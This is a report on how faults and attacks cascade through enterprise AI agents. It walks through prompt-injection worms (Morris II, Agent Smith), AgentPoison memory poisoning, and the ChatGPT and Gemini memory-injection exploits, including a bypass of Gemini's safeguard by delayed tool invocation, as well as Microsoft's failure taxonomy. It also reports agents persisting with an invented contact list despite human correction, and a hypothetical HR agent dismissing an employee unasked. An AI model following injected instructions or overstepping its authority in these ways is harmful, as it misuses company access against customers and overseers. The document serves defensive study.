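# Failure cascades in enterprise AI agents: memory poisoning, impersonation and the taxonomies that describe them

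## AI agents connected to company systems, and how one fault spreads

An AI agent is a language model that plans steps and acts through tools, with limited human direction. A tool is any function or service the agent can call, such as one that looks up an order, resets a password or issues a refund. Companies have begun to connect agents to the software they use to store customer cases, manage staff accounts and handle money. These connections make agents useful, but they also mean that a false statement in one system can lead an agent to change something in another.

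A *cascade* is one fault that spreads through agents, tools or workflows and causes harm beyond where it began. An attacker may plant the fault or the model may make a mistake, and the steps that follow can look much the same in both cases.

### The loop inside an agent

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes an agent as running in a loop of planning, acting and observing until the task is done. The model produces only text. Surrounding software, called the "harness", reads that text, runs any tool requested in it, and puts the result back into the model's input. "Planning" here means producing text that resembles what a person would write when planning.

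Suppose a customer writes that the company has charged her twice and that she can no longer log in. The harness gives the model her message, the company's standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model might first ask to look up her account. The lookup shows two identical charges, so the model next calls the refund tool, then sends her a password link. Finally, the agent writes a closing note on the case and perhaps stores a short note for later sessions. No programmer wrote that sequence, and a slightly different complaint would have produced a different one. An older automated workflow is much easier to check because it follows a path that its developers can list in advance.

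### What an agent can change

Help-desk agents that reset passwords and grant access without human involvement are already on the market; Reid and colleagues give Moveworks as an example. The harm from a mistake depends on which system the agent can write to.

| System | What an agent with write access can change | What happens to the change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Case management | Notes, status, priority, contact details, the stated reason for a request | Staff and other agents read it as the account of what happened |
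| Identity | Passwords, second login factors, group memberships, new accounts | Other systems rely on it to decide who may do what |
| Billing | Refunds, credits, payment details, supplier invoices | Money moves, and the accounts include it |

These systems depend on one another. The help desk may need only a case note that the customer proved her identity by phone before it resets her password, and whoever then logs in can request a refund. A single false case note can therefore lead to a password reset and a payment without anyone breaking into the identity or billing software.

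Six cyber-security agencies from five countries describe a similar hypothetical attack, made up entirely of ordinary elements, in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). A company uses an agent to sort support tickets and fetch account details, then adds a third-party scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges. An attacker takes over the component. The agent still relies on its earlier permission checks, so the attacker can reach account-management functions and, from there, the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

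### Borrowed authority

Companies usually delegate authority to an agent in one of two ways. The agent may use the permissions of the person who gave it the task, so a clerk's agent can open only what the clerk can open. Or it may use a service account, which belongs to a program and often has permissions broad enough to cover everyone the agent serves.

The first arrangement limits the harm to what that person could have done anyway, though an administrator's agent then has an administrator's powers whenever it reads an email. The second is simpler to run but makes incidents harder to investigate. Reid and colleagues describe cases in which investigators can identify the agent at fault but cannot trace the action to a responsible person, because several people share the agent's account.

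Either way, the agent typically shows its permission with an access token, a string of characters issued by an authorisation server that lets the holder take certain actions for a limited time. With the common "bearer" type, anyone who copies the token can take the same actions until it expires. A valid token shows only that the account may issue refunds, not that this customer is owed one.

Most agents need tools from several vendors and usually connect to them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 400 million monthly downloads of MCP software kits. Downloads don't measure working deployments, but the figure suggests that the standard has become common. According to the official MCP site, a host application creates a separate client for each server it connects to, and each server offers tools, data and prompts.

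The Model Context Protocol (2026) project announced a revision on 28 July that makes every request self-contained and includes the client's identity in it. In the published example, a client identifying itself as "my-app", version 1.0, calls a search tool with the query "otters". That label identifies a program but is not evidence that any person wanted the search. Permission has to come from a separate authorisation step, which an earlier version of the specification left optional.

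Agents can also pass work to each other. The Agentic AI Foundation describes the four objects that a second standard, A2A, provides for this purpose:

- an agent card, which lists an agent's identity, its abilities and how to authenticate to it;
- a task, with its own identifier and history;
- a message, which may be plain text;
- an artifact, meaning whatever the task produced.

In the 2025 text of the A2A specification, the client acts for "a user or another system". After three such hand-offs, several programs may separate the user from the last agent, which has only a message from a program whose agent card it recognises.

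### What an agent remembers

A language model keeps nothing from one session to the next, and its input starts with only what the harness puts there. Agents make up for this with memory, which is information they store in one session and retrieve in later ones.

Designers describe an agent's memory with three terms from psychology. *Semantic* memory holds facts, such as that a supplier invoices in euros. *Episodic* memory holds records of events, such as a refund in March after a courier lost a parcel. *Procedural* memory holds how to do things, such as confirming the delivery address before sending a replacement.

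*Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by Microsoft's red team, staff who attack the company's own products to find weaknesses. They tested an email assistant that had all three kinds. The assistant had tools to read and write each kind, and no person approved what it stored.

A false fact will mostly distort answers on one subject, while a false procedure is likely to do more damage because it can alter every case it applies to. A false episode may serve as a precedent. In practice, these categories overlap. The instruction that the Microsoft team planted went into semantic memory, where the assistant was supposed to keep facts.

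A memory store soon grows too large to fit into the model's input, so the system has to pick out a few entries. A common method turns every note into an embedding, a list of numbers calculated so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The system converts the current request in the same way and scores each note by the cosine of the angle between the two:

similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

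Here q is the embedding of the request and d is the embedding of a stored note. A score near 1 means the two texts are about much the same thing, and the system adds the highest-scoring notes to the model's input. The score does not depend on who wrote the note, when they wrote it, or whether it is true. A false note about refunds can therefore score as high as a true one on a refund question, and the system may fetch it every time the subject comes up.

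Companies use the same technique, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), to fetch passages from manuals and policies. Somebody in the company normally wrote those documents, whereas an agent that can write to its own memory adds to it while working, partly from what strangers have sent it.

### Data, instructions and the confused deputy

The company's instructions, the customer's message, the tool results, the retrieved notes and the messages from other agents form a single sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), and the model predicts what comes next. Current models enforce no boundary within that sequence between the company's instructions and text from anyone else, David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025.

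He draws a comparison with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types text into a web form and the database runs it as a command. Programmers learned to prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the text so that the database cannot run the text as a command. A language model has no such separation. If a recruiter's system uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides an instruction in his CV to approve him, the model may well follow it.

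This is *indirect prompt injection*, in which someone places instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent follows them. Microsoft calls it XPIA, for cross-domain prompt injection. The attacker needs no access to the agent, only a way to put text where the agent will read it. A support desk provides one because it accepts text from outsiders.

Developers can make the attack harder by training models to favour the operator's instructions, marking off outside content, and filtering out suspicious passages. David C objects that each of these measures adds a distinction that the underlying technology lacks, and he thinks that nobody may ever close the gap completely. That forecast could be wrong. His claim about current models is firmer because it concerns how they process text, not how often a particular attack works. A company that deploys an agent today should assume that some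 injections will succeed.

He suggests thinking of the model as a *confused deputy*, a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority on behalf of a person who lacks it. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", so they can only limit what it can do when confused.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent that installs software patches and has broad write access to company machines. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clear the firewall logs. The agent does both because its own permissions allow it. The employee did not steal a password and could not have deleted the logs himself.

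The same problem can arise one layer down, in the connecting software. The Model Context Protocol (2026) security guidance warns that attackers can exploit MCP servers that sit between a client and another company's service, and it calls the problem by the same name.

David C quotes a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. The rule is sound, but a support agent reads messages from strangers all day, and no stranger should be able to reset an account or approve a refund. Under a strict version of the rule, the agent couldn't do either while handling those messages, and it would lose most of what the company bought it for. A firm that connects such an agent to identity or billing systems anyway has accepted some risk that a message will confuse the agent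 into misusing its access, in exchange for the work it does.

### The fault and its routes

The original fault might be an injected instruction, a stolen token or a figure that the model made up. It spreads mostly through ordinary features built for good reasons. If a company fixes the original fault but overlooks the routes it spread through, copies of it will remain in the places it reached.

Reid and colleagues use a narrower term, "cascading reliability failure", for an erroneous output that one agent passes to another and the second accepts as valid. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, gives cascading failures a separate category in its list for agents. Reid and colleagues also cite a study by Barrak of a pipeline with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed plan at the first step was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected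 only a small fraction of the errors that reached them.

Faults spread most slowly through **shared memory**. One agent stores a false note, and another agent, or the same one weeks later, retrieves it and acts on it. By then, the message that planted the note may no longer be available.

A fault can spread through **shared records** even when agents have no memory feature and nobody has deliberately linked them. Reid and colleagues recount a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies have their own computers and share a group chat and files. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event when one, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, which the agents then treated as proof that the list was real. They searched for the list for four days, while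 humans repeatedly told them that it did not exist. Using models from different companies did not stop the error. This is one anecdote, with no attacker and nothing lost except time. But a customer case is also a shared file, and a false entry marking a customer as "verified" would matter more than an invented contact list.

**Delegation** can spread a fault from one agent to another. An agent tends to treat a request from another agent as already authorized, so an agent with few permissions can get a forbidden action done by asking one with more. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) gives an example of why a company would want agents to delegate, in which an HR agent processing a new hire needs IT agents to provide access and finance agents to set up payroll. If the HR agent accepted a fictitious employee, the IT and finance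 agents could do their own jobs correctly and still give that employee a login and a salary.

**Shared credentials** can spread harm even when agents exchange no text. If several agents use the same key, an attacker who steals it from the least important one can act as any of the others. The blast radius (all the systems and records that a compromised component can affect) then depends on what the key gives access to and very little on the agent's purpose.

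Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026 and found that agents linked by design were still rare. The main exception was coding, where one agent hands pieces of a task to others. The finding is tentative because it covers only a selection of firms in a fast-changing market, but it suggests that long chains of delegation across HR, IT and finance are mostly a near-future risk. Shared records and credentials are already a risk, because two agents that have never exchanged a message can still read the same case file or use the same service account.

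### Why a cascade can pass for normal work

Ordinary software failures spread too. When a billing database goes down, the services that depend on it start to fail, requests time out, error rates jump and somebody's phone rings. It is unpleasant, but the failure is usually visible and engineers can follow the errors back to their source. (Conventional software can also corrupt data silently for months, so the difference is one of degree.)

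An agent cascade may leave no error to trace. The reset and the refund both succeed, the agent closes the case, and the dashboard shows completed work. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. Because these actions all use a trusted identity, the audit logs look legitimate, which delays detection.

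Late detection adds to the damage because staff and other agents keep relying on the false entries during the dwell time, the period between a compromise and its detection. Each piece of legitimate work based on a false entry makes that entry harder to identify. A restart often clears the fault in a crashed server, but it doesn't remove a note already in an agent's memory or reverse a refund that has already left the bank.

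## 2023 to early 2025: the first attacks that persisted or passed between agents

Until early 2023, most researchers who studied attacks on language models assumed that the attacker was the user. The attacker typed a message that got a chatbot to reveal its system prompt or write something its developer had forbidden. This mostly affected the attacker's own session, so researchers had little reason to ask whether an attack could outlast the conversation or reach anyone else.

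In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) dropped that assumption and introduced the term "indirect prompt injection". To test the idea, they built a chat application on GPT-4 with tools for searching the web, handling email, reading an address book and keeping notes. The tools were mock-ups that returned prepared content and could not reach any real system.

In one demonstration, the application read an email containing an injected instruction, looked up the user's contacts and sent the instruction on to them, where other assistants might read it in turn. In another, an injection led the model to save part of the attack in its notes. The researchers then reset the session. The model behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory, and then it took up the attacker's instructions again. (The instructions were to talk like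 a pirate.)

They also tested a real product, Microsoft's Bing Chat, by hiding instructions in web pages on their own machines and opening those pages with the chatbot in the browser's sidebar. Bing Chat followed the instructions and in most cases kept following them for the rest of the conversation. At the time, it ended a chat if the user typed a known jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training), but it didn't block the same sort of text when it came from a page.

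Greshake and colleagues gave examples of these attacks but did not report how often the attacks worked. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) points out that the team ran most of the experiments by hand on testbeds they had built. In one of their tests, injections aimed at a code-completion tool became much less effective inside larger programs. But their central claim, that models do not keep data and instructions apart, has held up well. David C made the same point for the National Cyber Security Centre almost three years later.

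### An email that copies itself

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) made one out of ordinary text. They called it Morris II after the Morris worm of 1988, because students at Cornell created both.

The worm depends on a prompt that makes a model repeat the prompt in its own output. Cohen and colleagues write this as

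G(w ‖ x ‖ y) → payload ‖ x

where G is the model, x is the self-copying prompt, w and y are whatever text surrounds it, and ‖ means that one text follows another. The payload is the harmful part of the output, such as private data. Any model that reads this output receives x again.

Their target was an email assistant that answers messages automatically and stores all correspondence in a retrieval database, to use as background for later replies. The worm spreads in four steps:

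1. The attacker sends an email containing x, and the assistant stores it.
2. Somebody else writes to the same user, and the assistant retrieves the attacker's email as background.
3. The model follows x and writes a reply that includes both x and personal details from the other retrieved emails.
4. The recipient's assistant stores the reply, so it now carries x as well.

The attack works without anyone clicking on anything. The stored email takes effect only when the assistant happens to retrieve it, which could be long after it arrived.

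Cohen and colleagues tested this with 50 real emails from one author's academic account, running 250 queries in all. They varied how many stored emails the assistant retrieved for each reply. The results for Google's Gemini Pro were as follows:

| Stored emails retrieved per reply | Chance that the worm was among them | Chance that the model copied it and leaked data | Incoming emails per new infection |
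|---|---|---|---|
| 5–15 | 5–10% | 100% | 10–20 |
| 20–30 | 20–60% | 40–80% | 2–5 |
| 35–50 | 65–100% | 0–30% | About 10 |

Retrieving more emails made the worm more likely to be among them, but it also made Gemini less reliable at copying the worm. The worm therefore worked best with a moderate number of retrieved emails. GPT-4 showed broadly the same trade-off.

Cohen and colleagues calculated the last column by multiplying the chance of retrieval by the chance of copying and leaking; they did not release the worm among a group of assistants and count the infections. All the emails came from one inbox, and an attacker's message might be retrieved much more or less often in a billing department. They also counted only exact copies of the prompt, so they may have missed imperfect copies that would have worked.

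The researchers built a second version for assistants that let a model decide whether to answer, forward or discard each message. By making tiny changes to the picture in a real promotional email, they got the open model LLaVA to mark the email for forwarding instead of as spam. This version spreads as soon as it arrives, but the attacker needs a copy of the target model, or a similar one, to compute the changes.

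Cohen and colleagues ran everything on virtual machines on their own laptops and reported the findings to OpenAI and Google. *Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) later repeated the text attack on Falcon3, an open model released in December 2024, and found that it still worked. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi presented a revised study, *Here Comes the AI Worm* (2025), at a major computer-security conference. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the revised study used 2,000 messages from 20 Enron employees, and in one configuration about one generated message in five compromised a new assistant. These results are better evidence than a test on one researcher's inbox, but they still come from a laboratory rather than from a worm spreading through public email.

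### Infection among agents that meet at random

A month before Morris II, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had asked in *Agent Smith* how fast an infection could spread through a very large population of agents. Each simulated agent was a copy of LLaVA-1.5, a model that reads text and images, and had a short text history and an album of up to ten pictures. In each round, the simulation paired the agents at random. One agent in each pair chose a picture from its album and asked a question about it, and the other answered and kept the picture.

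The attack used a single picture with distortions too slight for a person to notice. Gu and colleagues computed the distortions so that an agent would choose the picture from the album whatever the topic, and would produce a particular harmful sentence on seeing it. The agents then spread the picture by chatting as designed. With one of 256 agents infected at the start, between 88% and 94% of the agents had produced the sentence at least once by round 16, and nearly all had by round 24.

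The paper is best known for its simulation of a million agents, almost all of which became infected within 27 to 31 rounds. Its opening figure shows the infection starting from one agent, but according to the experimental section, the researchers placed the picture in 1,024 albums at the start to save computing time.

They describe the spread with an equation much like those used for infectious diseases:

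dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

Here c is the share of agents carrying the picture and t is time in rounds. β is the chance that a carrier asking a question passes the picture to a partner that lacks it. γ is the chance that a carrier loses the picture in a given round, as newer pictures push it out of the album. α is the chance that a carrier produces the harmful text, so the share of agents producing it is αc.

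The first term counts new carriers. A chat can add one only if the agent asking has the picture and the agent answering does not, which happens with probability c(1 − c). This is divided by two because there are half as many chats as agents. The second term subtracts the agents that recover.

If β is greater than 2γ, the share of carriers rises towards 1 − 2γ/β. Otherwise the infection dies out. Starting from one carrier among N agents, the time needed to reach some share c_T is approximately

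T = [2/(β − 2γ)] × [ln N + ln(c_T(β − 2γ)/(β − 2γ − c_Tβ))]

Suppose one of 1,000 agents carries the picture, with β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1. The infection will level off at 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 75% of the agents. It will reach half the agents after 3.33 × (6.91 + 0.41), or about 24 rounds. (The equation treats time as continuous; calculating round by round gives 27.) With a million agents it would take about 47 rounds, so making the population a thousand times larger only roughly doubles the time. But if γ were 0.5, the infection would die out in a population of any size.

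Gu and colleagues suggest that defenders aim to bring β down to 2γ or below, but they leave open how to do this in practice. Cutting the album from ten pictures to two makes agents recover faster. This delayed the point at which 90% of agents were infected at once from round 17 or 18 to about round 23, but it did not stop the spread.

They also tried injecting written instructions, which infected no agents. The attack's fast spread depended on a picture computed against the particular models in use. In a population that was half LLaVA and half InstructBLIP, the picture worked only after they had computed it against both models.

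### Why company workflows spread faults differently

In the equation, any agent can meet any other with equal probability in every round, but company agents mostly have fixed routes. If an intake agent passes cases to a billing agent, which passes entries to a ledger agent, an infection that starts at intake can move only two steps. With a 0.8 chance of passing at each step, it reaches billing 80% of the time and the ledger 64% of the time. An infection that starts at the ledger does not spread unless another agent reads what the ledger agent writes.

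Fixed routes can also be worse than random ones. If forty agents read the same case file, one false entry can reach all of them without passing from agent to agent. An orchestrator, which divides a task and delegates the parts to other agents, can spread an error in a similar way because every agent downstream takes instructions from it. A formula based on average contact cannot represent either case.

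A single value of β is also doubtful. Gu's agents all did the same job, but in a company one agent may forward a customer's whole message while the next passes on only an account number and an amount. The second hand-off would probably remove injected text but still pass on a false amount.

The assumption about recovery is probably the most misleading for a company. Agents in the simulation recovered because their albums were small and new pictures kept arriving. A company may keep case notes for years, for good reasons, and γ is close to zero unless somebody finds and removes the false note.

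Finally, the equation counts every agent equally and assumes there are enough of them for chance to average out. A company might have only six agents, and the one that can issue refunds matters much more than the other five. Agent Smith is good evidence that an attack can spread through normal communication between agents without further help from the attacker, but I would not use its curve, or any similar one, to forecast an outbreak in a finance department.

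### Written instructions passed between models

Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* (October 2024) describes written injections that pass from one language model to another inside a multi-agent system. These are closer to what a company might face than doctored images are, because agents in a workflow mostly exchange text. An attacker might reach only the agent that reads outside messages and rely on it to pass the injected instruction to the others.

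*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) lists 14 attack routes specific to systems with several agents and tests them all on a six-agent system meant to resemble one in production. Injections succeeded 31.2% of the time at first and 4.2% of the time after four changes to the system's architecture. The result comes from one system, but it suggests that companies can greatly reduce successful injections by changing how their agents are connected, even if they can't fix the models.

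Researchers have also demonstrated worms that spread outside email. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) breaks published attacks into stages, from first entry to final harm. It includes a demonstration called AgentHopper, which spread between coding assistants through shared code repositories. Two of the three worms it examines completed five stages, more than was typical for any other type of attack. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports that worms spread across different agent platforms, again in a controlled research environment.

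### A trigger for poisoned memory

Other researchers studied how an attack persists in one agent. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, July 2024) describes an attack on agents that retrieve past experience or reference material before acting. The attacker adds a few malicious entries to the store of this material and chooses a trigger, a short phrase that makes the agent retrieve those entries when a request contains it.

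The method exploits the similarity score that retrieval systems use. An algorithm searches for a phrase that moves the embedding of any request containing it into a small region away from ordinary requests. The malicious entries sit in the same region, so they score highest whenever the phrase appears. Requests without the phrase retrieve normal entries, so the poisoning is hard to notice in everyday use. The search also favours phrases that read as natural text. The attacker does not have to train or alter the model.

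Chen and colleagues tested the method on three existing agents and found it more effective than four earlier attacks. However, the attacker needs a way to write to the store, and the trigger must appear in a later request. Later benchmarks such as *MemoryDojo* (2026) assume a weaker attacker, who can alter only something the agent reads during a task and relies on the agent's own memory system to store it.

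### ChatGPT's memory

OpenAI introduced a memory feature for ChatGPT in February 2024 and extended it to free, Plus, Team and Enterprise users that September, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024). The feature lets ChatGPT save details from one chat and use them in others. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who publishes as Embrace The Red, found that a website could also make ChatGPT save details to its memory.

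He reported this to OpenAI in May 2024. OpenAI closed the report, classing it as a model safety issue, not a security concern. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes the demonstration he sent in June, which was harder to dismiss. A user of the macOS app asks ChatGPT to look at an untrusted page, and text on the page causes it to save a lasting instruction. In every later chat, ChatGPT follows it by displaying an invisible image from the attacker's server, with the user's messages in the image's web address. The app sends the messages to the attacker when it requests the image.

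This combined a new weakness with an old one, the image leak that Rehberger had reported in April 2023. OpenAI had partly fixed the leak that December by checking addresses before displaying them, but only in the web version. The macOS and Android apps later shipped without effective protection. With memory, the leak could affect every later conversation instead of just one.

OpenAI closed the leak in the macOS app in September 2024, but websites and documents could still write to ChatGPT's memory, and a false memory could still shape its answers. Rehberger advised users to check their saved memories regularly. *ZombieAgent*, a later report by the security vendor Radware on its own findings, describes a shared file that again wrote lasting instructions into ChatGPT's memory and leaked data in later conversations.

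### Gemini's memory

Google had made this attack harder by generally preventing Gemini from using sensitive tools, including the one that writes to memory, while it was processing untrusted content. In February 2025, Rehberger published a way around this restriction in Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*.

The attack depended on the user's reply. When a user asks Gemini to summarise a document, hidden text in the document makes Gemini add an instruction to its summary to save certain facts if the user gives an ordinary reply such as "yes". The summary ends with a harmless question. When the user answers, Gemini treats the answer as a request to save the facts and calls the memory tool. In the demonstration, Gemini saved to memory that Rehberger was 102 years old and believed the earth was flat.

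Rehberger had reported the memory attack in December 2024 and the underlying technique, delayed tool use, more than a year earlier. Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini* describes the technique as a confused deputy problem in the product then called Bard. Techzine reports that Google responded to the earlier findings by restricting how Gemini displayed links, which blocked the known way of getting data out but did not address delayed tool use.

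Google rated the memory attack as low in both likelihood and impact. In a statement to Ars Technica, quoted in Slashdot's *New Hack Uses Prompt Injection To Corrupt Gemini's Long-Term Memory*, it argued that the attacker had to trick someone into summarising a malicious document and then triggering the injected text. It also said that Gemini's memory had a limited effect on a user's sessions. Gemini displayed a notice when it saved a memory. Rehberger replied that the effect on an individual could still be significant, and recommended that Gemini ask for explicit confirmation before saving.

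Google's rating seems reasonable to me for a personal assistant that remembers nicknames and favourite foods, but it would not be for a support agent. Support staff summarise documents from strangers all day, so an attacker hardly needs to trick them into it, and the agent's memory may hold a supplier's bank details. The method also undermines the common safeguard of letting an agent act only after a person agrees, because the user in the demonstration said yes to a different question.

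Nassi, Cohen and Yair later demonstrated 14 attack scenarios against Gemini-powered assistants, using emails, calendar invitations and shared documents. They treated permanent memory poisoning as one of five categories. OWASP also later cited Rehberger's Gemini case in its work on agents.

### What the early tests left out

By early 2025, researchers had shown that injected text could persist after a reset, remain in a database and spread to another assistant. None of them had tested this in connected business systems where the agents held real permissions. Greshake's tools returned prepared answers, and Cohen's email assistant ran on the researchers' laptops. Gu and colleagues got their agents to produce a harmful command, but it called a placeholder function that printed a line of text. Rehberger attacked real products, though each attack affected the memory of one person's account.

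A company would want to know how often a planted note leads to a changed password or a wrong payment, whether permission checks or a human approver would catch it first, how long the note would go undetected, and how many records would need correcting afterwards. The early demonstrations could not show this because their agents had no passwords to change and no money to pay out.

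## April 2025: Microsoft's first taxonomy of agent failures

On 24 April 2025, Microsoft published its red team's taxonomy of 27 ways in which an agent or a group of agents can fail. The team could test agents that Microsoft itself was building, which gave it an advantage over most of the researchers who attacked agents in 2023 and 2024. It had published a similar list for conventional machine learning in 2019, and in 2020 it worked with the research organisation MITRE and 11 others on a catalogue of attacks that became MITRE ATLAS.

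### How the team made the list

Bryan and colleagues call their method a failure mode and effects analysis. Reliability engineers developed the technique in the late 1950s to study military systems. An analyst goes through a system part by part, asks how each part could fail, and records how that failure would affect the rest of the system. In an engine, one failure mode might be a coolant valve that sticks shut, and its effect would be overheating.

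Agents have no standard list of parts, so the team based its analysis on their abilities: acting autonomously, observing an environment, changing it, remembering, and collaborating with other agents. The team looked for failures in existing systems and in systems people expected to build.

The red team catalogued failures from its tests of Microsoft's own agents and reviewed code and threat models. Staff from across the company, including its research, security-response and responsible-AI groups, checked and refined the categories. The team also interviewed outside practitioners who were developing agents and agent frameworks.

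This is a sensible way to collect possible failures, but it reveals little about how common they are. The paper does not give the number of interviews or systems tested, or mark which entries came from observed failures. Apart from the email-assistant test, it offers only short hypothetical scenarios, so readers can't tell failures the red team caused from those interviewees worried about.

Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), which introduced a second version, calls the first "largely forward-looking". It reports that a year of further tests confirmed some predictions and falsified others, but doesn't say which ones were falsified. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) instead describes the first version as a list of "concrete breakdowns", which makes it sound like a record of failures that had already happened.

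### Safety or security, novel or existing

The taxonomy distinguishes security failures from safety failures. A security failure compromises the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, meaning that private information gets out, someone alters what the system does, or it stops working. A safety failure harms users or society, for example by giving one group of users worse service than another.

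A failure is *novel* if it can occur only with agents, and *existing* if it has already appeared in other AI systems but agents make it more likely or more harmful. Ten of the 27 failures are novel, six in security and four in safety. In one of the novel safety failures, a company hands its bookkeeping to agents, and by the time it loses access to them, nobody on the staff knows how to do the accounts.

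The security half looks like this:

| Security failure | Group | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agent compromise | Novel | An attacker gives an existing agent new instructions, or a model that ignores its restrictions |
| Agent injection | Novel | An attacker adds a malicious agent to a system of several agents |
| Agent impersonation | Novel | An attacker adds a malicious agent that the others accept as one they already know |
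| Agent provisioning poisoning | Novel | An attacker tampers with the process that creates new agents |
| Agent flow manipulation | Novel | An attacker ends, redirects or reorders the steps of a workflow |
| Multi-agent jailbreaks | Novel | Agents produce a jailbreak through their exchanges, so filters miss it |
| Memory poisoning | Existing | An attacker adds content to an agent's memory that shapes its later actions |
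| Targeted knowledge base poisoning | Existing | An attacker corrupts reference material that an agent consults |
| Cross-domain prompt injection (XPIA) | Existing | An agent follows instructions contained in data that it reads |
| Human-in-the-loop bypass | Existing | An attacker avoids the human approval step, or gets a person to approve something harmful |
| Tool compromise | Existing | An attacker takes over a tool that the agent calls |
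| Incorrect permissions | Existing | An agent can do more than its user may do, and an attacker exploits the difference |
| Resource exhaustion | Existing | An attacker makes agents use up capacity that others need |
| Insufficient isolation | Existing | An agent's actions, such as running code, affect systems outside its intended scope |
| Excessive agency | Existing | An agent with too little direction takes decisions that nobody expected it to take |
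| Loss of data provenance | Existing | Agents pass on data without the record of where it came from |

In the paper, a security failure doesn't require an attacker. The paper's example of one such failure, excessive agency, is an agent that helps managers with staff problems and has access to every function of the HR system. A manager asks for advice about an underperforming employee, and the agent dismisses the employee.

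The division between safety and security failures is awkward for anyone tracing a cascade. The contact list that a model invented in the AI Village would count as a safety failure, because hallucinations are in that half, but the same list would count as a security failure if an attacker had planted it. A company that finds a false record and doesn't yet know who wrote it needs to consult both halves.

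### Compromise, injection and impersonation

In the paper's scenario for agent compromise, an attacker uses a jailbreak to tell an agent to reject all future requests. This changes the agent's instructions, so it refuses the next user's legitimate request. Bryan and colleagues expect agent compromise mainly in multi-agent systems that give users broad, direct access to the agents. A compromised agent could also intercept data passing between other agents, or steer work around the agents that are supposed to check it.

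In agent injection, an attacker adds one or more agents to a system without changing the existing ones. In one scenario, the attacker gets into the code that defines the system, adds an agent that will reveal restricted data to anyone who asks a particular question, and then asks that question. In another, a group of agents makes decisions by consensus, and the attacker adds ten more that always vote the same way. If the group had nine members and decided by simple majority, the added agents would win every vote.

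In the paper's hypothetical example of agent impersonation, an attacker adds an agent named "security_agent" to a system that already has one by that name. When the workflow sends a task to "security_agent", the task goes to the impostor.

The three are easier to tell apart in a single workflow. Suppose a company's agents pass every large refund to "security_agent", which checks it for fraud:

- After a *compromise*, the original "security_agent" approves fraudulent refunds because it now follows the attacker's instructions. Its name, login and history are all genuine.
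- After an *injection*, the system has an extra agent, perhaps called "refund_helper", which interferes with refunds in some other way. The original "security_agent" is still following its own instructions.
- After an *impersonation*, there are two agents called "security_agent", and the refunds go to the wrong one. The real one has nothing to do.

Impersonation is therefore a special case of injection, in which the other agents also mistake the new agent for an old one. This can mislead staff who have to repair the system. If they trace the bad refunds to "security_agent", they might inspect the original, find its instructions in order, and conclude that the fault is elsewhere. Giving each agent a unique identifier, as the paper recommends, would help staff distinguish the impostor from the original, but it would not reveal a compromised agent, because that agent's identifier is genuine.

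Bryan and colleagues don't explain why the workflow in their example would choose the newcomer over the original, and a framework that rejected duplicate names would block this attack. An impostor could still use a slightly different name or pose as something other than an agent. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) also lists impersonation of tools, services and MCP endpoints, which it warns can expose credentials or redirect what an agent does.

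The taxonomy also has an entry called "user impersonation", which covers agents that pass for humans. In its example, a new employee mistakes a colleague's scheduling agent for the colleague and gives it important information, which nobody acts on. The taxonomy has no separate entry for the reverse case, in which an outsider convinces an agent that he is a legitimate user, though this is a much greater threat to a help desk that resets passwords. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a list of 17 threats to agents, treats the impersonation of agents and of users as a single threat.

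### The other three novel failures

In provisioning poisoning, an attacker gets into the pipeline that sets up new agents and adds a step that appends text to each one's system prompt. Every agent created afterwards has a backdoor that activates only when a user's request contains a certain pattern. Deleting one of these agents does little, because the pipeline keeps producing more.

Flow manipulation changes which steps run and in what order. In the paper's example, an attacker writes a prompt that makes one agent end its output with the word STOP. The framework treats that word as the signal to finish, so the workflow ends early. If a fraud check was due to run next, the attacker has bypassed it without having to deceive the fraud checker or send it anything.

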